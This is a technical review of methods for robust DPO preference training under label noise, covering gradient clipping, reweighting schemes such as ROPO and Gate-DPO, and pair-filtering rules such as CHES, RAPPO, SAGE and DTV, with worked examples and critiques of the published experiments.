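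The clipped models ended with higher accuracy than the unclipped one but also a higher loss (0.70 against 0.45 at $c = 10$), so clipping changed the path of training and not only how far the models moved along it. For thresholds up to 100, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to $c$, as the formula predicts when the cap applies to most slopes.

Clipping gave a much smaller benefit in training with exact gradients. In a single-seed test, accuracy was 87.8% without clipping, 88.2% with a cap on each example and 88.6% with a cap on the batch. Equalising the examples therefore can't explain the whole gain in zeroth-order training. Gollapudi and colleagues point out that the cap also limits the noise from the random direction, which permits a larger learning rate. DPO uses exact gradients, so these smaller gains are probably the better guide to how clipping would affect it.

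### Which examples the cap affects

The researchers changed some SNLI labels at random to see which examples the cap affected. With 30% of the labels wrong, the clipped model reached 73.7% accuracy and the unclipped one 68.1%. The cap applied more often to the mislabeled examples, which had larger gradients. The clipped model's advantage grew with the share of wrong labels up to about 50% and then disappeared, because the cap began to limit the gradients of correctly labeled examples.

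Gollapudi and colleagues found similar results in a pruning test. They trained a model without clipping, ranked the examples by loss, and trained a new model on the lowest-loss examples. On both SNLI and the sentiment task SST-2, accuracy peaked when they dropped the 10% of examples with the highest losses. Clipping on the full dataset did slightly better than the best pruned model and required only one training run.

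But large slopes don't always indicate wrong labels. One example that often hit the cap paired a picture caption about an excavator with the sentence "a child was there", which was wrongly labeled as implied by the caption. Another example was only ambiguous. To separate mislabeling from ambiguity, the researchers corrupted 10% of the labels and divided the training set into three parts: the corrupted examples, the 15% that kept their original labels but hit the cap more than 375 times, and an easy core of the remaining 75%.

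| Training data | No clipping | Cap on each example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy core | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Core and hard examples | 80.4% | 81.3% |
| Core and corrupted examples | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| All three | 77.6% | 79.4% |

On the easy core, clipping had no advantage. The unclipped model lost 1.1 points when the hard examples were added, and the clipped model lost none. But the five-seed experiment implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points between unclipped runs, so if each figure in this table comes from one run, a one-point difference could be chance. The hard group also mixes difficult examples with ones that were already mislabeled in the original dataset, like the one about the excavator.

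Clipping improved accuracy but worsened calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The average gap between the two was 2 percentage points without clipping and 11 to 14 with it. Hard examples normally penalise a model for being confident and wrong, and the cap weakens that penalty. When the researchers removed the hard examples from the training data, even the model trained without clipping became overconfident.

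All of these tests used classification tasks, not preference training. Each task had a few possible answers, one of them correct, whereas a preference pair may have no correct answer.

### Why a cap doesn't stop wrong labels

Practitioners have often used norm clipping against wrong labels. In *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe an argument by Menon and colleagues (2020) that it is unsuitable for this. In a linear model, an example's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the model's score. Capping the gradient therefore caps the slope, as if the loss curve became a straight line beyond some point. A wrongly labelled example can lie far out on that line, where its gradient stays at the cap however implausible its label becomes.

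Menon and colleagues instead capped the gradient with respect to $p$, the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The usual loss, $-\log p$, has a slope of size $1/p$. Capping the slope at $\tau$ gives

$$\ell(p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p > 1/\tau,\\ 1 + \log\tau - \tau p & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This loss can't exceed $1 + \log\tau$. For a model with two possible answers, its slope with respect to the score is $\tau p(1-p)$ when $p$ is below $1/\tau$, which falls to zero as $p$ does. A label to which the model assigns almost no probability therefore contributes little to the gradient.

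The argument also applies to DPO, whose loss is $-\log p$ with $p = \sigma(\rho)$. The weight $\sigma(-\rho)$, which multiplies $\beta$ in the gradient, never exceeds 1, so DPO already has the straight-line loss that Menon and colleagues objected to. A lower cap only makes the line less steep. The table compares DPO's weight with the weights under a cap of 0.5, the modified loss at $\tau = 4$, and ROPO, a method for noisy preference data. A negative margin means the model has moved against the recorded label.

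| Margin $\rho$ | DPO | Capped at 0.5 | Modified loss, $\tau = 4$ | ROPO, $\alpha = 14$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

None of these rules can detect a wrong label at the start of training. Every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of one half, as the derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows. A pair's gradient therefore has the same length whether its label is correct or wrong, so a cap affects it the same way.

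Wrong and correct labels start to produce gradients of different lengths only as the model learns. If the margin in favour of the true preference is $m$, the wrong label produces a gradient $e^m$ times as long as the correct one would, or 1.65 times as long at $m = 0.5$. The gradient's length also depends on the difference between the two responses' log-likelihood gradients, whose size can easily vary by more than a factor of 1.65 from pair to pair. A length cap will therefore often shrink the gradients of long or unusual pairs that are labelled correctly.

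Capping each pair can also make the model too confident. For example, if 20% of the labels in a group of similar pairs are wrong and each pair's gradient has length $10\,\sigma(-\rho)$, the gradients from correct and wrong labels balance without a cap when the model gives the true preference a probability of 80%. With a cap of 1, each wrong label's gradient has length 1, so the two sides balance when each correct label's gradient has length 0.25, which corresponds to a probability of 97.5%. The model favors the majority label in both cases, but the cap makes it nearly certain of a preference that one label in five contradicts. This may be the preference-training counterpart of the overconfidence in the SNLI models.

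Choosing the threshold is also difficult, because the gradients change during training. Ye and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the losses, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones. At each step they set the threshold so that the ratio of the two groups' average capped gradients stayed near a chosen value. Their method averaged 74.0% accuracy across five kinds of label error on the image dataset CIFAR-10, compared with 60.4% for a fixed threshold. When half the labels were randomly wrong, however, the two methods were almost equal, at 85.2% and 84.6%. In DPO the two bell curves would coincide at first, because every pair starts with the same loss.

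### Giving less weight to pairs the model contradicts

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, reshaped DPO's weight so that it falls when the model strongly disagrees with the label. Their method, Robust Preference Optimization (ROPO), replaces $\sigma(-\rho)$ with

$$w(\rho) = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-\rho)\,\big[1+\alpha\,\sigma(\rho)\big].$$

The constant $\alpha$ is at least 1 and was 14 in the main experiments. The fraction in front scales the highest weight to 1. With $\alpha = 14$, the weight peaks at a margin of −0.14, close to the margin at which every pair starts, and decreases on either side.

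The corresponding loss is a mixture of the DPO loss and $\alpha$ times $\sigma(-\rho)$. The second term equals $1-p$, so it is a straight line in $p$, like the tail of the loss that Menon and colleagues proposed. If a share $\eta$ of labels is wrong at random, the average of this term over correct and wrong labels is

$$(1-\eta)\,\sigma(-\rho) + \eta\,\sigma(\rho) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,\sigma(-\rho).$$

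As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, minimising this expression gives the same model as minimising $\sigma(-\rho)$ on clean data. The drawback is that the best model is always certain, so it gives a response a probability of 1 whether 55% of raters prefer it or all of them do. Liang and colleagues kept some of the DPO loss partly because it leads to softer probabilities.

ROPO never reduces a pair's weight to zero, even when the margin is very negative. The weight instead approaches $4\alpha/(1+\alpha)^2$, which is 0.25 for $\alpha = 14$. A pair at a margin of −3 still has 2.3 times the weight of a pair at +3, compared with 20 times in DPO. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, set a stricter standard, that a robust loss should give the same model parameters even when many labels are badly wrong.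 This property is called redescending. They proved that no existing alignment method had it and proposed Hölder-DPO, which does.

The full ROPO method also removes the pairs with the highest losses and generates new responses for their prompts. An ablation on Mistral-7B, trained on UltraFeedback, separates these steps. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval against an older OpenAI model, with GPT-4 as the judge:

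| Method | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Reweighted loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With removal of high-loss pairs | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With new responses as well | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Liang and colleagues call removal the most effective part, but in these figures reweighting appears to help more when labels are flipped. With 40% of labels flipped, reweighting added 3.7 points and removal another 1.7. With 20% flipped, reweighting added 1.4 points and removal another 0.6. On the original labels, reweighting appears to lower the score by 1.4 points. That comparison is not exact, because the DPO figure in that column is a published score for another team's model, Zephyr-7B-β.

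The gains were much larger for summaries of Reddit posts. On Mistral-7B with the original labels, the full method won 79.0% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and DPO won 63.0%. With 40% of labels flipped, the figures were 75.8% and 49.6%. Liang and colleagues take the gap on the original labels as a sign that the dataset contains many errors. But the full method also trains on newly generated responses, which could help even if every label were correct.

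ROPO is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. Luo and colleagues report that PLC-DPO beat ROPO at every rate of flipped labels its developers tried. Their own method, RW-DPO, performed about as well as PLC-DPO. The two methods won 54.1% and 54.0% of comparisons on average against a model that DPO had trained on clean labels. Ordinary DPO's win rate against the same model fell from 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped to 34.5% with 30%.

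RW-DPO flags pairs whose labels look wrong, and its results show how much such methods depend on earlier training. After one pass through the data, 17% to 42% of the flagged pairs had flipped labels. After a second pass, when the margins had grown, 24% to 50% did, so at least half of the flagged pairs still had their original labels.

### Compressing the highest losses

Winsorized DPO (wDPO), later renamed CompassDPO, compares each pair with the others in its batch. *CompassDPO* (2026) describes two controls based on the DPO margin, so neither needs a separate reward model.

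One control limits the size of updates by "soft-winsorizing" the highest losses in a batch, which means compressing them towards the rest. Compressing losses has a different effect from compressing gradients. If a rule replaces every loss $\ell$ above a level $T$ with $T + \kappa(\ell - T)$, where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1, it multiplies the gradient of each pair above $T$ by $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.2$ and $T = 2$, a pair at a margin of −3 has its loss reduced from 3.05 to 2.21 and its weight from 0.95 to 0.19. With $\kappa = 0$, which is ordinary winsorizing, the loss is constant above $T$ and the pair has no gradient, so the rule excludes it. Winsorizing the slopes, as in the SNLI experiments, would keep the pair at the highest permitted influence.

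A soft rule keeps some of the signal from a hard pair with a correct label, which is the stated aim of CompassDPO. But if the level $T$ is set from the losses in the batch, some pairs will lie above it even when every label is correct. A batch with unusually many wrong labels would also raise $T$, so more of the mislabeled pairs would fall below it.

The other control weakens updates that conflict with the preferences the model has begun to learn. It mixes losses for a limited number of pairs, and only after a warm-up period, once the margins are informative. If the mixing works as in conservative DPO and the reversed label gets a 30% share, the gradient weight at a margin of −3 falls from 0.95 to 0.65.

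The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safe and unsafe responses. With four base models, CompassDPO was more robust than DPO and several of its variants, most clearly when the researchers flipped some of the labels. Safety comparisons may suit the method unusually well because many have a clear right answer. On a dataset of close stylistic preferences, a high loss would more often reflect honest disagreement between raters.

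### Weakening only the push against the dispreferred response

The methods so far multiply a pair's whole gradient by one number. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reduces only the part that pushes down the dispreferred response, which also changes the gradient's direction. The method addresses a problem that can occur even when the label is right.

A language model turns a score for each possible token into probabilities that sum to 1. A training step that pushes down one token lowers its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. The score of a token with probability 0.9 rises ninety times as much as that of a token with probability 0.01. If the rejected token was already very unlikely, pushing it down further frees almost no probability, but the step still widens the gap between the most likely token and the rest. Ren and Sutherland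 (2025) named this the squeezing effect. It can also lower the preferred response's probability, which is one way likelihood displacement can happen.

Gate-DPO, as the method is called, measures how unlikely the dispreferred response has become. In one version the measure $s$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities under the current model. The gate is

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big),$$

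with $\alpha = 50$ and $\tau = 0.10$ by default. The gate is 0.92 when the mean token probability is 0.15, 0.50 at 0.10 and 0.08 at 0.05. It multiplies the dispreferred response's term in the margin:

$$\rho_g = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - g\,\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right].$$

Training treats $g$ as a constant when it differentiates the loss. The preferred response then has weight $\sigma(-\rho_g)$, and the dispreferred one has $g\,\sigma(-\rho_g)$.

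The gate therefore increases the weight on the preferred response's gradient and reduces the weight on the dispreferred one's. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, $g = 0.05$, the preferred response's log-likelihood has not changed, and the dispreferred one's has fallen by 30. In DPO, the margin is 3 and both responses have weight 0.047. The gate reduces the margin to 0.15, which raises the preferred response's weight to 0.46, almost ten times its DPO value. The dispreferred response's weight falls to 0.023.

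Norm clipping would not help with this pair, since its large margin already makes its DPO gradient small. Mouiche and Bahi note more generally that squeezing can occur without a large gradient.

They tested the gate on four models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows changes in average log-likelihood for the smallest, Pythia-410M, after training on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Cal-DPO is an existing variant that pulls each response's change in log-likelihood towards a fixed target.

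| Method | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| Gate-DPO, mean token probability | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, lowest tokens | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |
| Cal-DPO, no gate | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |

Gate-DPO raised the preferred response's likelihood in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. This is strong evidence that it prevents the displacement it targets, at least in models of this size. But the problem was not equally serious everywhere. Ordinary DPO lowered the preferred response's log-likelihood by only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B on the same Anthropic data. On Pythia, Cal-DPO achieved most of the improvement without a gate.

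The version based on the lowest tokens sets $s$ to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, with $\tau = 0.005$. Its gate can't fall below 0.44, because $s$ can't be negative, yet it worked about as well as the version whose gate can fall to 0.007. The 10th percentile is probably very small for most responses, so this gate may often be close to one half. Testing a constant factor of one half for every pair would help show how much the per-pair trigger contributes. DPO-Shift, which applies the same factor to all pairs at each step, still lowered the preferred response's log-likelihood by 10.60, but its factor follows a different schedule.

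The evidence about response quality is much weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared gated models with their ungated versions on 30 prompts, and the gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time in each of 32 sets of comparisons. With so few prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 9 points. The 32 results are also far from independent, because they share the same prompts and come from only two base models.

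*Dynamics Aware Preference Optimization for Vision Language Models* (2026) uses a similar weight for models that process images. It first trains the model to be less overconfident, then scales the push against a dispreferred response by the average log-probability of that response's tokens.

Neither weight depends on whether the label is correct. In a mislabelled pair, the response marked as dispreferred is the better one, and a well-trained model may already assign it a fairly high probability. The gate would then leave the gradient at nearly full strength, and training would lower that probability.

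## Rules for removing whole pairs

A bad pair with reduced weight still takes computation and can do harm. An exclusion rule instead computes a score for each pair and gives some pairs zero weight. Minimum vote counts and ComPO's low-margin and skip rules work this way. Four newer rules use other quantities: the similarity of the two responses, the pair's difficulty for the model, the estimated usefulness of the pair's gradient, and the gradient's agreement with those of other pairs.

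Testing an exclusion rule takes two comparisons. Comparing against a model trained on the full dataset shows whether exclusion helps. Comparing against a model trained on a random subset, the same size as the filtered dataset, shows whether it matters which pairs are excluded. The second comparison is needed because a smaller dataset also means fewer or noisier updates, which alone can help a model that would otherwise train for too long. Published experiments often include only the comparison with full data.

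### Similarity between the two responses

Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors, or hidden embeddings, over the tokens of the preferred response, and $H^-$ the sum over those of the dispreferred one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2,$$

and a higher score means more similar responses. With $H^+ = (2, 0)$ and $H^- = (1, 2)$, the score is 2 − 4 = −2. If the dispreferred response were three times as long with the same average embedding, $H^-$ would be (3, 6) and the score would rise to 2. To remove this effect of length, the filtering experiment used a version that replaces each sum with an average over the response's tokens.

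The CHES score is closely related to the condition for likelihood displacement under DPO, $g_+^\top g_- > \|g_+\|^2$, where $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the log-likelihood gradients of the preferred and dispreferred responses. In the output layer, both sides are sums over pairs of tokens. Each term is the inner product of two hidden embeddings, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients were mostly positive in practice and set them all to 1. With that change, the left sum minus the right sum is the CHES score.

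To test the link, they ranked the pairs in two preference datasets by CHES and trained separate models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. Two other measures of similarity, edit distance and the inner product of the final embeddings, did not predict the losses. Because all the sets were the same size, this is good evidence that the choice of pairs affects displacement. It doesn't show an effect on response quality.

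In their filtering experiment, Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to unsafe prompts, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training with DPO on all the pairs was meant to make the models refuse more often, but Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. When the researchers computed the scores once before training and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, refusal rates rose, and by more than when they kept all the pairs and added a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

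The filter keeps only 5% of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The main comparison has no random 5% subset, so part of the benefit might come from training on less data. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and on those with two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell both times, although each set was smaller than the full dataset, so training on less data is less likely to explain the whole benefit.

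A simpler filter based on the judge's labels might have worked as well, because those labels already identified the pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, which tended to have the lowest CHES scores. CHES would be more useful on ordinary preference data, where no such labels exist, but Razin and colleagues leave its effect on general instruction following to future work.

### Difficulty under the reference model

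RAPPO (Reliable Alignment for Preference Policy Optimization) is a method that Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, presented at ICLR. It applies its rule to every batch during training:

1. Compute the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)$ for each pair.
2. Mark the pair as "unaligned" if the ratio is at most a threshold $\tau$, usually 1.
3. Rank the unaligned pairs by their current loss.
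4. Drop the $q$ pairs with the highest loss and train on the rest of the batch.

With $\tau = 1$, a pair is unaligned whenever the reference model assigns the dispreferred response at least as high a probability as the preferred one, and the gap may be large. Ranking by loss then selects the pairs that the current model contradicts most strongly, so a near-tie usually stays in the batch. Zhu and colleagues describe the dropped pairs as the hardest and most ambiguous, but "ambiguous" is misleading for pairs chosen this way. The ratio also isn't adjusted for length. Since longer responses have lower probabilities, pairs with a long preferred response are more likely to count as unaligned.

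Zhu and colleagues claim that RAPPO's selection gives at least as large an expected first-order decrease in the loss as other ways of selecting samples, with no more variance. They also bound the generalisation error and describe the bound as tighter than DPO's. The first claim can't hold for every dataset, because if all the labels were right and the high-loss pairs had large gradients in a useful direction, dropping them would slow the descent. It must therefore depend on an assumption that connects high loss with misleading gradients, and that connection is disputed for pairs that are hard but correctly labelled.

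On a controlled-generation task, DPO had a reward score of 1.551 and a toxicity rate of 6.3%. Dropping one pair from each batch of 32 raised the score to 1.663 and cut toxicity to 2.6%. The score was 1.681 with four pairs dropped and 1.643 with eight. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness was 34.8% higher than with DPO. The harmlessness score was 21% lower, which Zhu and colleagues count as a gain, so a lower score presumably means less harm.

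The comparison on the controlled-generation task covers DPO and three of its variants, but no run that drops random pairs. Such a run matters because dropping pairs makes the batch smaller, and the results also depend on batch size. One of the variants, SimPO, which uses no reference model, scored 1.554 with batches of 32 and 1.660 with batches of 16. Halving the batch helped SimPO about as much as excluding the first pair helped RAPPO on batches of 32, although excluding one pair in 32 makes the batch only slightly smaller.

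Other researchers have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about pairs that the reference model ranks against the label. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, keep a pair if the average log-likelihood per token differs enough between the two responses, whichever response the reference model favours. Their rule drops the near-ties and keeps the confident contradictions. They observed that pairs with larger gaps also had larger differences in the quality scores that GPT-4 had assigned. These are the results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the trained model's answers out of 10:

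| Model | All pairs | Best filtered result | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.96 | 7.13 | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.40 | 7.80 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.74 | 7.88 | 57% |

Each figure comes from the best of two or three thresholds, which makes the filter look somewhat better than it is, and there was again no comparison with a random subset. But Diwan and colleagues at least show that a model can be trained without most of the near-ties and do no worse on this benchmark.

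Yuan, Yu and colleagues, in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, keep the contradicted pairs and change the loss instead. They argue that DPO stops learning from these pairs too early, a problem they call premature satisfaction. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-likelihood 50 below the dispreferred one's, and training has narrowed the gap to 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO margin is 3 and the pair's weight is only 0.05, although the model still finds the dispreferred response far more likely. Yuan and colleagues set the reference gap to zero whenever the reference model favors the dispreferred response. The margin becomes −2 and the weight 0.88, so the pair keeps a large weight until the model ranks the responses as the label does. This helps when the label is right, but it also makes mislabeled pairs more harmful.

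### Usefulness of the gradient

A rule can also select the pairs whose gradients promise the largest improvement. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, developed such a rule, SAGE (Stability-Aware Gradient Efficiency), for mathematical reasoning. For a pair to which the model assigns the recorded preference with probability $p = \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin, they define the gradient's utility as

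$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)+\epsilon}.$$

The numerator is the squared slope of the loss with respect to the margin, and the denominator is the loss's curvature plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio comes from Newton's method, where it estimates how much a step adjusted for curvature can reduce the loss. Wu and colleagues call the pairs with the highest utility "stable confident errors", because the model ranks the responses in the wrong order by a large margin and the curvature is low.

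SAGE applies the idea as follows:

1. Before training, a judge model grades the pairs, and the grades divide them into easy, medium and hard groups.
2. Training runs in intervals, each with its own pool of pairs. The first pools are about 90% easy pairs, and the last contain 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard.
3. At the start of each interval, the current model scores every pair in the pool. The score is the sum of the two responses' utilities divided by their total length in tokens, and it needs no backpropagation.
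4. The model trains on the highest-scoring share of the pool. This share falls from 100% to 40% over the course of training.

The scores have to be recomputed because they change with the model. The rank correlation between the pairs' utilities at early and late checkpoints was below 0.5.

For a single margin, dividing by curvature doesn't change how pairs are ranked. Without $\epsilon$, the utility simplifies to $(1-p)/p$, which falls steadily as $p$ rises, and it still falls when $\epsilon$ is added. Ranking by utility is therefore the same as ranking by loss. A pair with $p$ near one half, where the curvature is highest, still ranks between the confident errors and the pairs the model already gets right.

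SAGE's order can differ from the loss order because the score adds the two responses separately and divides by length. Let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be $\beta$ times the change in each response's log-likelihood since the reference model, and $L$ the total length. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the score is then

$$\frac{e^{-r_+} + e^{\,r_-}}{L}.$$

Before any training, both log-likelihood changes are zero and the score is $2/L$, so the shortest pairs rank highest. This does no harm in the first interval, when SAGE keeps the whole pool, but length still affects the score later. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair twice as long as an unchanged pair reaches the same score only if both of its log-likelihoods have moved about 7 in the wrong direction. A subset chosen by length alone would have been a useful control, since reasoning traces vary greatly in length.

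Wu and colleagues did include a random subset of equal size. They trained on 4,134 pairs with noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), a relative of DPO that treats each response as a separate classification. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | All pairs | Random subset | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.5% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 37.5% |
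| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.1% | 46.0% | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 56.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.8% | 70.8% | 70.0% | 71.8% |

The random subset did worse than the full data on all four models, whereas SAGE did better, so the gain can't come from using fewer pairs. But small benchmarks inflate the differences. On the 7B model, almost three quarters of SAGE's lead over the full data comes from two competition sets with 70 problems between them. The best evidence is a repeat on the 1.5B model with five random seeds. SAGE averaged 37.3%, the full data 36.1% and the random subset 35.3%, and SAGE's lead over the full data was statistically significant ($p \approx 0.008$).

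Selecting pairs by their current loss reached 36.3% on the same model in a single run. This is 1.1 points below SAGE's result in the main comparison, but the standard deviation between SAGE's seeds was 0.6 points, so it is unclear how much the more elaborate score adds. Removing the curvature term lowered results by 2.9 points on each of two harder benchmarks. Without this term, a response's utility can't exceed 1 and length has much more influence on the score, so the drop doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that the term hardly affects the ranking.

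The choice of dataset also protects SAGE from its main weakness, which is that it would rank mislabelled pairs near the top. Once the model has learned the true preference, a pair with the wrong label looks like a confident error. In mathematics, a program can check final answers, and Wu and colleagues discarded new pairs whose supposedly wrong response had the right answer, so few reversed labels should remain. On preferences that no program can check, the same rule could concentrate training on the labelling errors.

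### Agreement with other pairs

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, compare each pair's gradient with the gradients of other pairs in the same batch. Their method, Dynamic Trajectory Valuation (DTV), applies to several kinds of reinforcement learning as well as to DPO. For a batch of $b$ pairs with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_b$, the score of pair $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i^\top g_j.$$

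DTV scores each pair by the inner product of its gradient with the batch average. Before each update, it drops every pair with a negative score, so the number of excluded pairs varies from step to step. The rule assumes that most of the gradients in a batch point in a useful direction.

The sum in a pair's DTV score includes the pair's own gradient, which always adds a positive amount, $\|g_j\|^2/b$. Jia and colleagues call the result self-protection. Suppose 255 of the 256 gradients in a batch have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so that their average has length 0.063. If the remaining gradient has length 20 and points directly against that average, the other pairs contribute −1.25 to its score and its own gradient contributes 1.56. The total is positive, so DTV keeps the pair even though it is the one most opposed to the rest. In this example, any gradient more than 16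 times as long as the others would pass, whatever its direction. The leave-one-out version, DTV-Loo, averages over only the other pairs and would drop this one. Capping each gradient's length before scoring would also remove the protection.

In DPO, DTV-Loo has an advantage over rules based on the loss. Reversing a pair's label flips the sign of its score, so the rule can detect a reversed label at the first step, when the losses are still equal. For the same reason, the rule keeps whichever of a pair and its reversed copy agrees with the other pairs, so it can remove a correctly labeled pair that teaches something unusual.

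Jia and colleagues tested both versions on UltraFeedback with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using five random seeds. Random filtering removed a fixed share of the pairs, and reward-based filtering removed the same share with the lowest DPO margins, which are the pairs with the highest losses. In two of the conditions, the researchers also corrupted part of the training data. They gave each affected prompt two responses taken from other prompts, a dispreferred one marked as preferred and a preferred one marked as dispreferred. The table shows the final model's accuracy on uncorrupted held-out pairs:

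| Method | No corruption | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 53.9% | 50.1% | 43.0% |
| Random 10% removed | 54.2% | 50.2% | 43.3% |
| Reward-based 10% removed | 56.5% | 54.4% | 48.6% |
| DTV | 56.2% | 52.4% | 44.1% |
| DTV-Loo | 56.8% | 55.4% | 52.0% |

Random removal made almost no difference, so the choice of pairs matters. DTV-Loo's advantage over reward-based filtering is less certain. At the final checkpoint, the advantage was statistically significant only with 40% corruption, although DTV-Loo's average accuracy over training was significantly higher in all three conditions. DTV-Loo may also have removed more than 10% of the pairs. Jia and colleagues therefore raised the fixed removal rates to 20% and 40% in the 40% corruption condition, and DTV-Loo still did better.

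All these accuracies are low, since guessing would give 50%. Every method also finished with accuracy below its average over training, so the filters may have slowed a decline more than they improved learning. On a separate test of precise instruction following, DTV-Loo scored 42.4% against ordinary DPO's 49.4% without corruption, and 45.6% against 56.4% with 40% corruption. Strangely, ordinary DPO did better on this test after training on corrupted data, perhaps because following UltraFeedback's preferences more closely lowers the score. If so, a better filter would also lower it.

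The average over a batch is also noisy. Suppose a pair's inner products with 255 others have a true mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1. The pair's gradient is slightly aligned with the rest of the dataset, but in 21% of batches its average would be negative by chance and the rule would drop it. Pairs about rare subjects are probably most at risk, because few other pairs in a batch have related gradients.

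### Three pairs under four rules

An example with three pairs and invented numbers shows how the rules differ. The easy pair contains a correct answer to a factual question and an irrelevant one, with the correct answer marked as preferred. The ambiguous pair contains two good summaries with similar wording. The mislabelled pair resembles the easy one, but the irrelevant answer is marked as preferred.

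The average hidden embeddings of the preferred and dispreferred responses are (2, 0) and (0.5, 1.5) for the easy pair, (1.5, 1.0) and (1.5, 1.1) for the ambiguous pair, and (0.5, 1.5) and (2, 0) for the mislabelled pair. Under the reference model, the preferred response's log-likelihood exceeds the dispreferred one's by 15, −0.5 and −15 respectively. After some training, the DPO margins are 1, 0 and −1, with each response contributing half. Each response has 100 tokens. The gradient bracket, or unweighted update direction, has components of 2, 0.1 and −2 along the average update from the other pairs. Multiplying these by the DPO weights of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 gives the agreement scores.

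Suppose the CHES filter drops the highest-scoring pair, RAPPO drops one pair, SAGE drops the lowest-scoring pair, and DTV-Loo drops any pair with a negative score.

| Rule | Easy pair | Ambiguous pair | Mislabelled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHES, length-normalised | −3.0, kept | 0.1, **dropped** | −1.5, kept |
| RAPPO, $\tau = 1$ | loss 0.31, kept | loss 0.69, kept | loss 1.31, **dropped** |
| SAGE | 0.006, **dropped** | 0.010, kept | 0.016, kept |
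| DTV-Loo | 0.54, kept | 0.05, kept | −1.46, **dropped** |

SAGE favours the confident errors that RAPPO removes. If SAGE kept only one of the three pairs, it would keep the mislabelled one. Both methods can still succeed on their own data, because a confident error is usually the model's mistake in checked mathematics but more often the annotator's in subjective or carelessly labelled preferences.

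CHES drops the ambiguous pair because the model represents its two responses similarly. It keeps the mislabelled pair because those responses are clearly different, and the score is not designed to find wrong labels. DTV-Loo keeps the ambiguous pair by a small margin and could easily give it a negative score in another batch.

Which pairs are removed also depends on when the rules are applied. If all three margins were zero, as at the start of DPO, the ambiguous and mislabelled pairs would have the same loss, so RAPPO could not distinguish them. SAGE would give all three pairs the same score. The agreement scores would be 1, 0.05 and −1, so DTV-Loo would already drop the mislabelled pair.

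### Why a hard pair can look like a bad one

A fourth pair concerns the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. The preferred response corrects the myth, and the dispreferred one repeats it fluently. The label is right, but the model assigns the dispreferred response a higher probability because the myth appeared many times in its training data. This pair could easily have the same reference gap, margin and loss as the mislabelled pair, in which case RAPPO would drop both and SAGE would keep both.

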